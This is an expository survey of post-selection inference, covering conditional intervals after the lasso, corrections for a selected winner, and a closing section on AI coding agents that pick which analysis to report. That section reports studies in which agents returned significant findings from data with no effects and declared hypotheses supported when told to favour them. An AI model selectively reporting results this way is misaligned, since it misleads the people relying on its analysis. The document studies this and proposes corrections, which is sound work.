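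Suppose an analyst with one predictor starts with a penalty of 3 and lowers it to 2 if the predictor doesn't enter the model. If the predictor then enters with a positive sign, the estimate must lie between 2 and 3, but the fixed-penalty formula allows any value above 2. If the true coefficient is 5, the formula's interval always misses it in these cases, because even an estimate of 3 gives an upper limit of 4.93.

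In the diabetes example, Lee and colleagues set the lasso penalty using simulated noise rather than cross-validation. The penalty was twice the average, across simulations, of the largest inner product between the noise and any predictor, so the outcomes affected it only through the estimated variance.

### Why the expected length is infinite

The interval of length 38 in the table reflects a general property of the method. Kivaranovic and Leeb (2018) prove in *On the length of post-model-selection confidence intervals conditional on polyhedral constraints* that when the analyst conditions on the model and the signs, the expected length is infinite for every model with at least one predictor, whatever the true coefficients are.

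The uncorrelated case shows why. If the true value is $t$ standard errors below the threshold and $t$ is large, the estimates that get past the threshold mostly exceed it by very little. The excess is roughly exponential with mean $1/t$, so it is larger than $d$ with probability of about $e^{-td}$. The interval keeps the values of $t$ for which this probability is between 0.025 and 0.975, which means every $t$ from $0.025/d$ to $3.69/d$. Its length is therefore about

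$$\frac{3.66}{d}$$

when $d$ is small. Estimates just above the threshold are about as common at one small distance as at another, and the average of $1/d$ over such distances is infinite.

These intervals can look absurd. An estimate of 2.01 gives a 95% interval from about −367 to −0.17, which excludes the estimate and suggests that the coefficient is negative.

How often the intervals are very long depends on the true coefficient. If it is zero, about 8% of the predictors selected with a given sign have an interval longer than 100 standard errors. If it is 5, the figure is about one in 6,000. So an interval can have infinite expected length and still nearly always be short, as Kivaranovic and Leeb point out. The long intervals belong to predictors that the lasso barely selected, and for those the data left over after selection contain little information.

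When the analyst conditions on the model without the signs, the expected length is finite only if the permitted range for $T$ extends indefinitely in both directions. It does in the uncorrelated case, where no interval in the example above can be longer than 6.1 standard errors. With correlated predictors, changing one coefficient enough usually makes the lasso add or drop another predictor, so the range ends. In simulations with 100 observations, the expected length was typically infinite unless the penalty was large enough to exclude nearly all predictors or small enough to keep nearly all of them. An analyst can check the range for the data at hand, since it is already needed to compute the interval.

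*More powerful post-selection inference, with application to the Lasso* (2018) conditions on even less, namely that predictor $j$ was selected, regardless of which others were. The resulting intervals have bounded length. However, each interval is valid for a different collection of datasets, and Goeman and Solari give a numerical example in which the false coverage rate of the intervals as a whole exceeds its nominal level.

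### Adding noise before the selection

Tian and Taylor's remedy is to add a small amount of random noise to the outcomes $y$ before running the lasso. The analyst then computes the interval from the original $y$, conditional on the noisy version having led to this selection. Like data carving, and unlike data thinning, this method discards only the information that the selection reveals.

The added noise makes the probability of selection rise gradually as the estimate increases, instead of jumping from zero to one at the threshold. An estimate of 2.1 is therefore no longer at the edge of what could have been selected. In the uncorrelated example, if the noise has the same standard deviation as the estimate and the lasso selects the predictor with a positive sign, an original estimate of 2.1 gives an interval from −1.2 to 3.7, compared with −34.8 to 3.1 without noise.

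Kivaranovic and Leeb (2020), in *A (tight) upper bound for the length of confidence intervals*, prove that this holds in general for normal noise. If the estimate has standard error $\sigma_T$ and the noise adds a standard deviation of $\tau$ to it, the interval is always shorter than

$$\sqrt{1+\sigma_T^2/\tau^2}$$

times the plain one. With equal amounts of noise, the factor is 1.41, which is the price of an even data split. The split always costs that much, whereas here it is the worst case, and a clear winner costs much less. The same argument bounds the length of intervals from data carving when all the observations have the same distribution.

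The noise makes the selection less accurate. With a penalty of 2 and a true coefficient of 3, the chance that the predictor enters with the correct sign falls from 84% to 76%, and the chance that an irrelevant predictor enters rises from 5% to 16%. With noise half as large, these chances are 81% and 7%, but the interval can be up to 2.24 times as wide as the plain interval.

Adding noise also helps when the data aren't normal. In Tian and Taylor's example with a true mean of −0.5, the researcher could add noise from a Laplace or logistic distribution, which produce large values more often than the normal distribution does. When the mean passes the threshold, it is then mostly because the noise was large, and the data can be quite ordinary. The conditional formula becomes accurate in large samples, whatever the true mean is. The reported mean also approaches the true one as the sample grows,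 which it can't do without noise because the researcher would report only positive means.

*Post-ADC Inference* (2026) extends the idea to an optimizer that selects which data to collect. The optimizer uses responses with added noise, and the interval uses the original responses.

### Whether ordinary multiple testing does better

Goeman and Solari question whether conditioning on the selection is worth the loss of power. A method that keeps its error rate at or below 5% given each possible selection also keeps the overall rate at or below 5%, so it is a valid multiple testing procedure for all the hypotheses that could have been selected. A procedure that only has to control the overall rate can always reject every hypothesis that the conditional method rejects, and often more.

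When the predictors are uncorrelated and the lasso penalty is 2, an irrelevant predictor is selected with probability 0.0455, so the conditional p-value of a selected predictor is its ordinary p-value divided by 0.0455. The predictor is significant at the 5% level only if its estimate is at least 3.05 standard errors from zero. If there are twenty-one or fewer predictors in total, a Bonferroni correction over all of them, selected or not, has a lower cutoff. It also limits the chance of making even one false finding, which the conditional tests don't.

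For a hundred predictors, Bonferroni requires 3.48 standard errors, so the conditional tests reject more. But if none of the predictors matters, the conditional tests produce at least one false finding 20% of the time. Avoiding that requires also correcting for the number of predictors selected, and the conditional method then has the lower cutoff only if four or fewer are selected. On average, between four and five would be selected by chance alone, and real effects add to that number. Goeman and Solari reach the same condition for data splitting, where the conditional version does better only when the selector picks fewer candidates than expected from pure noise.

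They also simulated 100 hypotheses, up to ten of them real effects, and tested only the one with the smallest p-value. The conditional test, which compares the smallest p-value with the second smallest, lost power as they added real effects, because the second smallest also shrank. An unconditional test of the same hypothesis was more powerful in every setting.

Some of their general proofs are less practical than these examples. These proofs show that a conditional method can be improved by letting it make additional rejections at random until it has used up its error allowance, but no scientist would want those rejections.

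The main reply is that the two approaches address different questions. An unconditional procedure gains power by allowing more errors after some selections and fewer after others, which doesn't help someone who must act on one particular selection. Neufeld and colleagues add that unconditional coverage gives no clear way to compute a p-value for the selected hypothesis, whereas a conditional interval gives a p-value directly. An unconditional procedure also needs the full list of hypotheses, which nobody has if the analyst improvised.

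Goeman and Solari's argument is strongest when a researcher wants as many reliable findings as possible from a short list of predictors fixed in advance. With twenty such predictors, the conditional tests are hard to justify on grounds of power.

### Deriving the selection event from code

Any conditional method requires describing the set of datasets that lead to the observed choice, or at least sampling from it. Neufeld and colleagues note that deriving this set by hand takes a long time and must be repeated for each new selection rule. Sampling is sometimes possible but usually very inefficient.

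Katsuoka, Shiraishi and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Statistical Test for Rationally Expressible Algorithms by Selective Inference*, automate the derivation. Their software, AutoSI, takes a selection algorithm written as ordinary numerical code and works out the permitted range for $T$ by running it:

1. It holds $z$ fixed, so that every outcome is a linear function of $T$, and runs the algorithm with each number stored as a ratio of two polynomials in $T$. Adding, multiplying or dividing such ratios produces more of them.
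2. Whenever the algorithm compares two numbers, AutoSI records the comparison as a polynomial inequality. The result can change only where one of the polynomials is zero.
3. The nearest zeros on either side of the current $T$ mark out a stretch in which every comparison has the same result, so the algorithm makes the same selection.
4. AutoSI moves just past the end of the stretch and runs the algorithm again, until it has covered the line. The stretches with the observed selection make up the permitted range.

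The fourth step greatly affects power. Katsuoka and colleagues tested predictors chosen by a cross-validated lasso on seven real datasets. They rejected the hypothesis of no effect in 30% to 84% of trials, depending on the dataset, when they used the full range, but in 2% to 8% when they used only the stretch around the observed data. Using only that stretch means conditioning on every intermediate comparison in the computation, which is far more than conditioning on the selection itself.

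Earlier exact methods could handle only linear or quadratic inequalities, which was enough for a lasso with a fixed penalty and for cross-validation scored by squared prediction error. A more common score, $R^2$, divides the squared error by the total variation in the held-out outcomes. Comparing two penalties by their average $R^2$ over $K$ parts of the data gives a polynomial of degree $4K$, or twelve for the three parts in the experiments. AutoSI finds the polynomial's zeros numerically, so the higher degree takes more computing time but needs no new theory. In simulations with twenty predictors and no real effects, its false positive rate stayed at the 5% level.

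AutoSI was also more powerful than a Bonferroni correction in the simulations with real effects, but the correction was a weak baseline. It multiplied each p-value by the number of possible models, $2^{20}$, which amounts to a cutoff of about 5.5 standard errors. The PoSI cutoff for twenty uncorrelated predictors would be only 3.0.

AutoSI still assumes normal errors with a known covariance. The algorithm must also be deterministic, always finish, use only basic arithmetic, and branch by comparing numbers.

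### Why a training run remains out of reach

A neural network's training run doesn't meet these conditions. Networks and their training algorithms use exponentials, logarithms and square roots, none of which are ratios of polynomials. The algorithms also usually process the data in random order, although fixing the random seed would make the order reproducible.

Restricting training to basic arithmetic wouldn't be enough. A small two-layer network might predict $y$ as $uvx$, where $x$ is the input and $u$ and $v$ are the weights. Each step of gradient descent on the squared error changes $u$ by a multiple of $vx(uvx-y)$ and $v$ by the same multiple of $ux(uvx-y)$. If both weights are polynomials of degree $m$ in $T$, the new ones have degree $3m$, because the formula multiplies three weights together. The degree is 1 after the first step, 3 after the second and 9 after the third. After 41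 steps it exceeds $10^{19}$, and real training runs take many thousands of steps with far larger networks.

It is also unclear what the analyst should condition on. If the analyst conditions on the exact weights that training produced, almost any change to the data would change those weights. The permitted range then shrinks to the observed value of $T$, which leaves no information for the interval. Conditioning on a coarser event, such as one training recipe scoring higher than another, would leave some information, but the event's boundary depends on the outcome of training at every point along the line.

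Katsuoka and colleagues cite selective inference methods for deep neural networks, but these deal with the outputs of a network whose weights are already fixed. For example, a network might mark a suspicious region in a medical scan, and a doctor might want to test whether that region really differs from its surroundings. Many networks are piecewise linear in their input, so for a given scan the selection reduces to linear inequalities, much as it does for the lasso. Training is a different problem because the weights depend on the data.

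The remaining option is to estimate the selection event by rerunning the selector on altered data. Each rerun takes a fraction of a second for a lasso, but for a large network it means training the model again.

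## Intervals and estimates for the single winner

Conditioning on the selection is hard for a training run and fairly laborious for the lasso, but it is easy when the selector reports the candidate with the highest estimate. The runner-up's score is then the only fact about the other candidates that matters.

### The runner-up's score as a cutoff

Suppose the candidates' errors are independent and normal with a known standard error $\sigma$. Let $Y_k$ be candidate $k$'s estimate and $r$ the highest of the other estimates. Because $Y_k$ is independent of the others, fixing them doesn't change its distribution. Candidate $k$ wins when $Y_k$ is above $r$, so given the win and the other estimates, $Y_k$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu_k$, truncated from below at $r$.

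Inverting this distribution, as for a lasso coefficient, gives the interval. It consists of every $\mu$ for which

$$\frac{1-\Phi\big(\tfrac{Y_k-\mu}{\sigma}\big)}{1-\Phi\big(\tfrac{r-\mu}{\sigma}\big)}$$

lies between 0.025 and 0.975. The ratio is the probability that an estimate above $r$ would be at least as high as the one observed. The value of $\mu$ that makes it one half is a median-unbiased estimate, which is too high half the time and too low half the time, whichever candidate won.

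For example, suppose the best of sixteen prompts scores 76%, and each score has a standard error of 2 points. The plain 95% interval is 72.1% to 79.9% whatever the other prompts scored, but the conditional interval depends heavily on the runner-up's score.

| Runner-up's score | Median-unbiased estimate for the winner | Conditional 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 75.8% | 62.3% | 2.2% to 78.1% |
| 75% | 73.9% | 61.0% to 79.6% |
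| 70% | 76.0% | 71.9% to 79.9% |

When the winner leads by three standard errors, the correction is negligible. When it leads by only half a standard error, the interval extends fifteen points below its score. When the lead is very small, halving it roughly doubles the interval's length, as also happens with a lasso estimate just above its threshold.

The median-unbiased estimate for the winner is lower than the runner-up's raw score whenever the winner leads by less than 0.67 standard errors. The runner-up's score is uncorrected, so this doesn't mean that the runner-up is the better prompt.

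Scoring all the prompts on the same questions shortens the interval, because part of any luck that raised the winner's score also raised the others. If each pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, a lead of $\delta$ has the same effect as a lead of $\delta/(1-\rho)$ with uncorrelated errors. With a correlation of 0.5, the one-point lead in the second row counts as two points, and the interval shortens to 68.1% to 79.9%.

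### The hybrid interval

The conditional interval is good for clear wins and poor for near ties. The projection interval, which is the simultaneous interval for whichever candidate won, has the opposite problem. For sixteen independent prompts it runs from 70.1% to 81.9%, even if the winner is far ahead. Andrews and colleagues combine the two in a hybrid interval:

1. Compute a projection interval with a very small error rate $\beta$. They recommend a tenth of the total, or 0.5% for a 95% interval. With sixteen prompts, this interval is the winner's score ± 3.60 standard errors.
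2. Compute a conditional interval, but condition both on who won and on the target being inside the projection interval. For each possible $\mu$, the winner's estimate must now also be within 3.60 standard errors of $\mu$. More distant values of $\mu$ are therefore impossible, and the interval can't extend beyond the projection interval.
3. Raise the confidence level of the second step to $0.95/0.995$, or 95.5%, because the projection interval itself may miss. The overall coverage is then at least $0.995 \times 0.955 = 0.95$.

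With the runner-up at 75%, the hybrid interval is 68.9% to 79.7%, which is shorter than the projection interval and much shorter than the conditional one. With the runner-up at 70%, the hybrid interval is 71.8% to 80.0%, almost the same as the plain interval.

A user who needs only a lower limit can get a slightly tighter one. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) describes a version that allocates all of $\beta$ to the possibility that estimates are too high. For sixteen prompts, this reduces the 3.60 in the first step to 3.42.

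The San Jose site was the clear winner in the job-training experiment. Its estimated earnings gain was \$6,547, with a standard error of \$1,496, and the next-best site's estimate was \$2,093, about three standard errors lower. The plain interval was \$3,615 to \$9,479, the conditional interval \$3,485 to \$9,478, the hybrid interval \$3,420 to \$9,538 and the projection interval \$2,232 to \$10,862. The corrected point estimates differed from the original by at most \$3.

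Andrews and colleagues then forecast what a replication should have found if the programme worked equally well elsewhere. Their hybrid forecast interval, which allows for sampling error in both studies, was \$2,531 to \$10,529. The replication at twelve other sites found a loss of \$1,135. The original report gave no standard errors for the individual sites, so Andrews and colleagues imputed them from its other results, under restrictive assumptions. The two results would be compatible only if the standard errors were at least 1.7 times as large as the imputed ones.

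In simulations based on this experiment, hybrid intervals had a shorter median length than projection intervals in every setting, and they were far shorter than conditional intervals when the sites were similar. Andrews and colleagues also examined data splitting, and found that using only half the data to choose a site reduced the average true gain there by \$514, or more than a quarter.

In their second application, they selected the top third of neighbourhoods in each of the fifty largest US commuting zones, using estimates of how well children from poor families in each neighbourhood do as adults. This application has many more candidates, because each possible set of neighbourhoods counts as one. The outcome was how much higher children from the selected neighbourhoods end up in the national income distribution than children from the neighbourhoods where families with housing vouchers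 now live.

The uncorrected estimates averaged 12.25 percentile points and the hybrid ones 10.27. Hybrid intervals were about 3.5 points wide on average, projection intervals about 6 and conditional intervals about 20. The conditional intervals were so wide because, with so many possible sets, another one nearly always has an estimate close to the winner's. The hybrid interval was above zero in all fifty zones, but the conditional interval in only 28.

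Andrews and colleagues argue that conditional coverage is unnecessary here, because the question is whether choosing neighbourhoods by these estimates works in general. That is reasonable for a national policy, but a city about to move families into one particular set of neighbourhoods has a better reason to want the conditional guarantee.

The hybrid interval doesn't guarantee coverage conditional on which candidate won. Suppose two candidates' true values are six standard errors apart. The worse one wins in only about one dataset in 90,000, but when it does, its error is so large that the hybrid interval misses its true value more than half the time. The hybrid interval also lacks the projection interval's main advantage, which is that it is valid even if nobody knows how the winner was chosen.

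### The zoom correction

The hybrid interval needs normal errors with known variances and correlations, but the zoom correction of Zrnic and Fithian can do without these assumptions if the analyst can bound the probability of a large error for each candidate. The zoom correction is a form of simultaneous inference, but it uses the fact that the winner is the candidate with the largest estimate.

Let $\Delta_j$ be how far candidate $j$'s true value is below the best true value $\mu^*$. The method allows candidate $j$ an error of up to $\max(h, \Delta_j/2)$, and chooses $h$ so that all the errors stay within these limits with probability 95%. Candidates far below the best have wide limits that their errors rarely exceed, so almost all of the 5% error rate is available for the candidates close to the best.

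The large allowances do no harm, because a candidate with $\Delta_j > 2h$ can't win if every error stays within its allowance. Such a candidate's estimate is at most $\mu^* - \Delta_j/2$, which is less than $\mu^* - h$, and the best candidate's estimate is at least $\mu^* - h$. The winner must therefore be one of the candidates whose allowance is $h$.

The $\Delta_j$ are unknown, so the method considers every possible set of true values and rejects those for which the observed errors would exceed their allowances. The interval contains every value the winner has in any remaining set. Zrnic and Fithian prove that only one set needs checking for each possible value of the winner.

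If the analyst knows nothing about how the errors depend on one another, a Bonferroni version is available. The distance from the winner's score to the lower end of the interval is the $h$ that solves

$$\sum_j S\left(\max\Big\{h,\ \frac{\hat\Delta_j-h}{3}\Big\}\right)=\alpha ,$$

where $\hat\Delta_j$ is the winner's lead over candidate $j$, and $S(v)$ is the probability of an error larger than $v$ in either direction. For the upper end, $\hat\Delta_j + h$ replaces $\hat\Delta_j - h$. The interval is never wider than the Bonferroni one, and it approaches the plain interval as the leads grow. The hybrid interval doesn't quite do so, because it always sets aside $\beta$.

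However, the zoom correction helps only when the winner's leads are large. With sixteen prompts and a standard error of 2 points, the Bonferroni interval extends 5.9 points below the winner's score. The zoom correction shortens this distance only if some prompt trails by more than 23.6 points, and reducing it to 4 points requires all fifteen other prompts to trail by about 26 points. With a lead of 6 points, the hybrid interval extends slightly more than 4 points below the winner's score.

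In Zrnic and Fithian's simulations, the two methods gave intervals of similar width, though the hybrid intervals became wider when there were many candidates. But the weaker candidates in these simulations trailed by about ten standard errors or more, which favours the zoom correction. Zrnic and Fithian say that the hybrid method is usually the most powerful one when the errors are normal with known correlations. They suggest using the zoom correction for the hybrid method's first step, an idea they credit to Isaiah Andrews.

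The zoom correction is more useful for leaderboards, where the dependence between scores is hard to describe. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by showing users two anonymous answers and asking which they prefer, so every comparison affects two models' scores. Zrnic and Fithian applied the zoom correction to Chatbot Arena's 2024 data to list the models that could truly be the best. When models were ranked by the share of comparisons they won, the list had six models, compared with nine for the Bonferroni correction. When they were ranked by a score that allows for the strength of each opponent, the list had one model instead of two.

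The method can also give an interval for a candidate other than the winner, even if someone chooses that candidate after seeing the results. A company could deploy a cheaper prompt that came a close second and still have a valid interval, though usually a wider one.

### Choosing the winner partly at random

Adding noise before running the lasso softens its selection threshold, which shortens the conditional intervals. Two methods from 2026 similarly soften the sharp cutoff at the runner-up's score by making the choice of winner partly random. Both keep the conditional guarantee, which the hybrid interval and the zoom correction do not.

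Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, select the top $k$ candidates with a random rule. When $k = 1$, the probability of choosing candidate $j$ is proportional to

$$\exp\left(\frac{Y_j}{\tau s}\right), \qquad \tau = \frac{q}{\ln K},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the candidates' scores. The user sets $q$, which limits the average loss in score from not always taking the top candidate to $q$ times $s$. With sixteen prompts, $s = 3$ points and $q = 1$, a prompt that scores one point below the leader has 40% of the leader's chance of being chosen.

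The formula also makes the interval easy to compute. Conditional on the choice, the density of the chosen candidate's estimate is its normal density multiplied by the probability of that choice. The selection rule is explicit, so the analyst knows this probability exactly.

Bakshi and colleagues tested the method on normal measurements, success rates, paired comparisons and measures of how much each variable contributes to a prediction, selecting the top three candidates each time. The 95% intervals reached their stated coverage in every test and were at most as long as those from the zoom correction. Selection quality fell slightly, and much less than with an even data split.

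For normal data, intervals based on the sharp cutoff were on average 5.5 times as long when the third and fourth candidates were close, and twice as long when they were well separated. For success rates, they were 1.7 and 1.2 times as long, respectively. These ratios are rough because the sharp-cutoff intervals have infinite expected length, and a simulated average depends on how many near ties occur.

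*Inference after selection on randomized p-values* (Perry and Witten, 2026) describes a method that needs only a p-value for each candidate. The method splits each p-value $p$ into two parts, one for selection and one for inference. With a parameter of one half, it assigns the square root of $p$ to one of the parts at random, then multiplies that square root by a random number between 0 and 1 to get the other part. For example, a p-value of 0.0001 might become 0.01 for selection and 0.003 for inference. If the null hypothesis is true and $p$ is uniformly distributed, the two parts are independent and uniform.

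The selector picks the candidate with the smallest selection part. The simplest test then uses the winner's inference part. A more powerful one uses its original p-value and, at the 5% level, rejects the null hypothesis if that p-value is at most

$$\max\big\{0.05 \times p',\ 0.0025\big\},$$

where $p'$ is the runner-up's selection part. The second term is what the randomness buys. Suppose the two smallest original p-values are 0.001 and 0.0012. The ordinary conditional test compares the first with 0.05 times the second, which is 0.00006, and finds nothing. If the randomized rule selects the first candidate, 0.001 is below 0.0025, so the result is significant however close the runner-up was.

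Perry and Witten prove that the test keeps its error rate given the selection if the p-values are independent and, under the null hypothesis, small ones are no more likely than large ones. They also extend it to dependent p-values and derive confidence intervals with conditional coverage. Randomizing doesn't always increase power. If the selector reports only candidates with p-values below a fixed cutoff, the randomized test with its parameter set to one half has the same overall power as the ordinary conditional test.

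Both methods require the user to accept the first random draw. A company that redraws until its favourite prompt comes up has used a different selection rule than the one the methods assume.

### Why no estimate is unbiased

A median-unbiased estimate is too high half the time, but its average can be far from the truth. The average of the conditional estimate is minus infinity because near ties push the estimate so far down. Putter and Rubinstein proved in 1968 that with normal data, no estimate of the selected candidate's true value is right on average for all possible true values.

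The case of two candidates shows why. Let their true values differ by $d$, and let both errors have standard deviation 1. The average excess of the higher estimate over its target is

$$\sqrt2\,\phi\big(d/\sqrt2\big)=2f(0),$$

where $f$ is the probability density of the difference between the two estimates. The bias is therefore proportional to the density at an exact tie. When $d = 0$, it is 0.56, the value given earlier for two equal candidates.

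An unbiased estimate must subtract a correction that averages $2f(0)$ for every $d$. Suppose we subtract $1/w$ whenever the lead is less than $w$. The lead is that small with probability about $2w f(0)$, so the average correction is about $2w f(0) \times 1/w = 2f(0)$. This becomes exact only as $w$ shrinks to zero, when the correction is infinite and applies only to exact ties, which never happen. No other formula works, because two different functions of normal data can't have the same average for every possible true value.

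A second stage of data removes the problem. If the company tests the winning prompt on fresh questions, the new score alone is unbiased. The old score can still make the estimate more precise. Suppose the second stage is as large as the first, and let $W$ be the average of the winner's two scores. Averaging the second score over all the ways in which the same $W$ could have arisen, given that the first score beat $r$, gives

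$$W-\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt2}\,\frac{\phi(b)}{\Phi(b)},\qquad b=\frac{\sqrt2\,(W-r)}{\sigma}.$$

This estimate is unbiased given which prompt won, and it is at least as precise as the second score alone. If the winning prompt scores 76% at first and 73% on the new questions, the simple average is 74.5%. The formula also gives 74.5% if the runner-up is at 70%, but it gives 73.0% if the runner-up is at 75%, so in that case the first score has almost no effect.

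### Which error matters

A company may want to know how good its chosen prompt is, how good the best available prompt is, or how much it loses by choosing the wrong one. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, separate these questions. The selective bias is the winner's estimate minus the winner's own true value. The global bias is the same estimate minus the true value of the best candidate. Regret is the best candidate's true value minus the winner's, so

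$$\text{selective bias} - \text{global bias} = \text{regret}.$$

For two candidates whose true values are one standard error apart, the average selective bias is 0.44 standard errors, the average global bias is 0.20 and the average regret is 0.24. An estimate that is right on average for the chosen candidate is therefore too low for the best one, on average, by the amount of the regret. Correcting the reported number does not reduce regret, which depends only on which candidate the company picks.

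Berman and colleagues compared corrections in simulated experiments with two treatments. When the treatments were equally good, cross-fitting was the least biased method. It selects on one part of the data, evaluates on the other, then swaps the parts and averages the results. When the difference between treatments was small or moderate, cross-fitting still had the least selective bias, but a bootstrap correction had less global bias. When the difference was large, the uncorrected estimate had the least bias of both kinds.

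A manager can't simply follow these recommendations, because they depend on the size of the difference, which the experiment is meant to measure. Berman and colleagues also propose an interval that adapts to the apparent difference, and it reached its stated coverage in all their simulations. Their proof covers each fixed pair of true values as the sample grows. Andrews and colleagues warn that this kind of guarantee isn't enough, because at any sample size, some near ties are close enough to make such an interval unreliable. The proofs by Andrews and colleagues cover all near ties at once, but only for a fixed number of candidates.

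### Bayesian estimates

A Bayesian analysis needs no correction for selection if its prior distribution is right, as Philip Dawid explained in a 1994 paper on selection paradoxes. The posterior distribution is already based on all the data, which determine the winner, so learning which candidate won doesn't change it. Suppose the true accuracies of prompts vary around a known mean with the same standard deviation as the noise. The posterior mean then halves each prompt's measured distance from that mean, including the winner's, which on average removes exactly the winner's curse. But this guarantee averages over true values drawn from the prior. With a flat prior, the Bayesian interval is the plain interval, which fails badly when many candidates are equally good. Estimating the prior from the data helps only if its assumed shape is about right. In the neighbourhood simulations of Andrews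 and colleagues, the coverage of intervals based on an estimated normal prior ranged from less than 1% to over 80%, depending on the commuting zone.

### What the selector must be like

Frequentist methods for the single winner assume a finite list of candidates, fixed before scoring. If a tuner writes new prompts in response to earlier scores, a different score for the eventual winner might have led to different competing prompts. The runner-up's score then no longer separates datasets that lead to the same choice from those that don't.

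They also assume that each score is right on average and that its error distribution is known or can be estimated well. If a reward model overrates one prompt by ten points, that prompt may win by a wide margin, and the conditional interval will then barely correct its score.

The selector must also follow the stated rule. Taking the maximum includes choosing the largest test statistic, choosing by a weighted index of several outcomes, and checking whether a single estimate exceeds a fixed threshold. It doesn't include choosing the site with the largest earnings gain among those where exam results didn't get worse, which needs its own derivation. Andrews and colleagues add that people who look at the corrected interval and then choose a different candidate have changed the rule, so the new choice needs a new correction. An automated selector that receives corrected scores as feedback would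 change the rule in this way every round.

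## AI agents that choose which analysis to report

When a coding agent (a language model that can read files and write and run code) is given a dataset and asked for a finding, it looks at the data, fits some models and reports one of them. It has no fixed list of candidates and no written selection rule, so the corrections for a single winner don't apply. But researchers can reset an agent and run it again on different data with no memory of the first run, which they can't do with a human analyst.

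### Significant findings in data without effects

In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) simulated a randomized trial of an imaginary employment-support programme. Each dataset had 2,000 participants at four sites and nine outcomes, such as employment, earnings and distress, measured after 6 and 12 months. The programme had no effect on any outcome. They asked an AI agent for "one compelling, defensible finding to motivate its next study" and invited it to compare outcomes, follow-up times and groups of participants. They also told it to explain its choice and discuss how exploratory the finding was.

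Four agents each analysed 100 such datasets. The last two columns of the table are shares of the reports with a significant finding.

| Agent | Reports with a significant finding | Median number of tests the agent counted | Opening gives a corrected p-value | Opening warns that the finding fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% | 90 | 7% | 1% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% | 312 | 25% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 342 | 7% | 65% |
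| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 378 | 10% | 54% |

The individual tests were sound. When the researchers ran GPT-6-Luna's chosen analyses on new datasets without effects, between 4.1% and 5.9% of the results were significant, as expected at the 5% level. The excess came from the choice of analysis. Ninety independent tests would give at least one significant result 99% of the time. But the number of tests doesn't fully explain the excess, because Claude Opus 5.5 counted the most tests and led with a significant finding least often.

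More than half of the two Claude models' reports of significant results opened with a statement that the finding failed a correction or could be due to chance. A human reader would probably notice this warning, but software that collects only the returned p-values would not.

### Why other experiments found less

In two other studies from 2026, agents analysed real survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. Dozens of human research teams had already analysed these data and reached conflicting conclusions.

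Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 a short statement of belief for or against immigration, but did not instruct them to reach a particular result. Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds and then reported one of the hundred. Estimates from the pro- and anti-immigration agents were almost the same in the first round, diverged over the next nine, and diverged further when the agents chose what to report. The final gap was 72% as large as the one between human researchers with opposing views. A smaller gap remained when the link between immigration and attitudes had been randomly scrambled.

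Gunsilius and colleagues reproduced this result with the same model but not with newer ones. None of the Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna agents reported a significant result in the direction of its assigned belief.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, went further and told agents to select the results that best matched the hypothesis that immigration reduces support. They ran Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex twenty times each with and without this instruction. The estimates barely changed. The share of estimates that were significantly negative rose from 19% to 26% for Claude Code and from 23% to 25% for Codex.

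However, Claude Code declared the hypothesis supported in 2 of 20 runs without the instruction and in 18 of 20 with it, while Codex went from 3 to 5. In 12 of the 20 instructed runs, Claude Code's plan contained no criterion for what would count as support, and it declared support in at least 10 of those 12. It rarely loosened a criterion it had stated.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged over all the estimates an agent produced, whereas Gunsilius and colleagues looked at the one it put first. An agent can run the same regressions under both instructions but report a different one under each, which leaves the average unchanged. Claude Code produced about 53 estimates per run, and roughly a fifth were significantly negative even under the neutral prompt, so it had many significantly negative estimates to choose from.

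The requests also differed. An assigned belief about immigration favours results in one direction, and newer models seem to ignore it. Any significant result satisfies a request for one compelling finding, and an agent can provide one while trying to be helpful and honest. GPT-6-Luna did not follow its assigned beliefs but still found something significant in 97 of 99 datasets without effects. The trial data also gave agents far more freedom than a single hypothesis about immigration, because they could choose among eighteen outcome measurements and any subgroup of participants.

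### The selection multiplier

Gunsilius and colleagues' correction is meant to provide a conditional guarantee that when the agent reports an analysis whose null hypothesis is true, the test rejects that hypothesis at most 5% of the time.

Let $p_k$ be the p-value of analysis $k$, and let $\hat k$ be the analysis that the agent reports. If the null hypothesis is true and someone fixed the analysis in advance, $p_k$ is uniform between 0 and 1, so it falls at or below $t$ with probability $t$. Bayes' rule gives the probability once the agent has selected the analysis:

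$$P(p_k\le t\mid \hat k=k)=P(p_k\le t)\,\frac{P(\hat k=k\mid p_k\le t)}{P(\hat k=k)}=t\,\lambda_k(t).$$

The selection multiplier $\lambda_k(t)$ is how often the agent picks the analysis when its p-value is $t$ or lower, divided by how often it picks the analysis overall. The corrected p-value is the reported p-value times the multiplier at that value, $p_k\,\lambda_k(p_k)$. Given the selection, the corrected p-value is again uniform under the null hypothesis, because any continuous variable becomes uniform when put through its own distribution function.

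If the results don't affect the choice, the multiplier is 1 and the p-value needs no correction. If the agent reports an analysis only when its p-value is at most 0.05, the multiplier is 20 for every significant result, and a p-value of 0.01 becomes 0.2. Between these extremes, an agent might pick analysis $k$ with probability $1-p_k$, where $p_k$ is its p-value. The multiplier for a p-value of $t$ is then $2-t$, so 0.05 becomes 0.0975.

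Only two probabilities are needed to calculate the multiplier. Let $a_1$ be the chance that the agent picks analysis $k$ when its p-value is at most $t$, and $a_0$ the chance when it is higher. Then

$$\lambda_k(t)=\frac{a_1}{t\,a_1+(1-t)\,a_0}.$$

### Estimating the multiplier by replay

The agent's final analysis is a program, so the researcher can run it on any dataset with the same columns. That makes it possible to estimate $a_1$ and $a_0$ as follows:

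1. Draw random subsamples of the original data, and run the saved program on each. Sort them into those where its p-value is at most the reported one and those where it is higher.
2. Start a fresh copy of the agent on subsamples from each group, with the original prompt.
3. Ask each copy to state the statistical model and null hypothesis it settled on. Then show it the original agent's description and ask whether the two match.
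4. Use the share of matches in each group as the estimate of $a_1$ or $a_0$.

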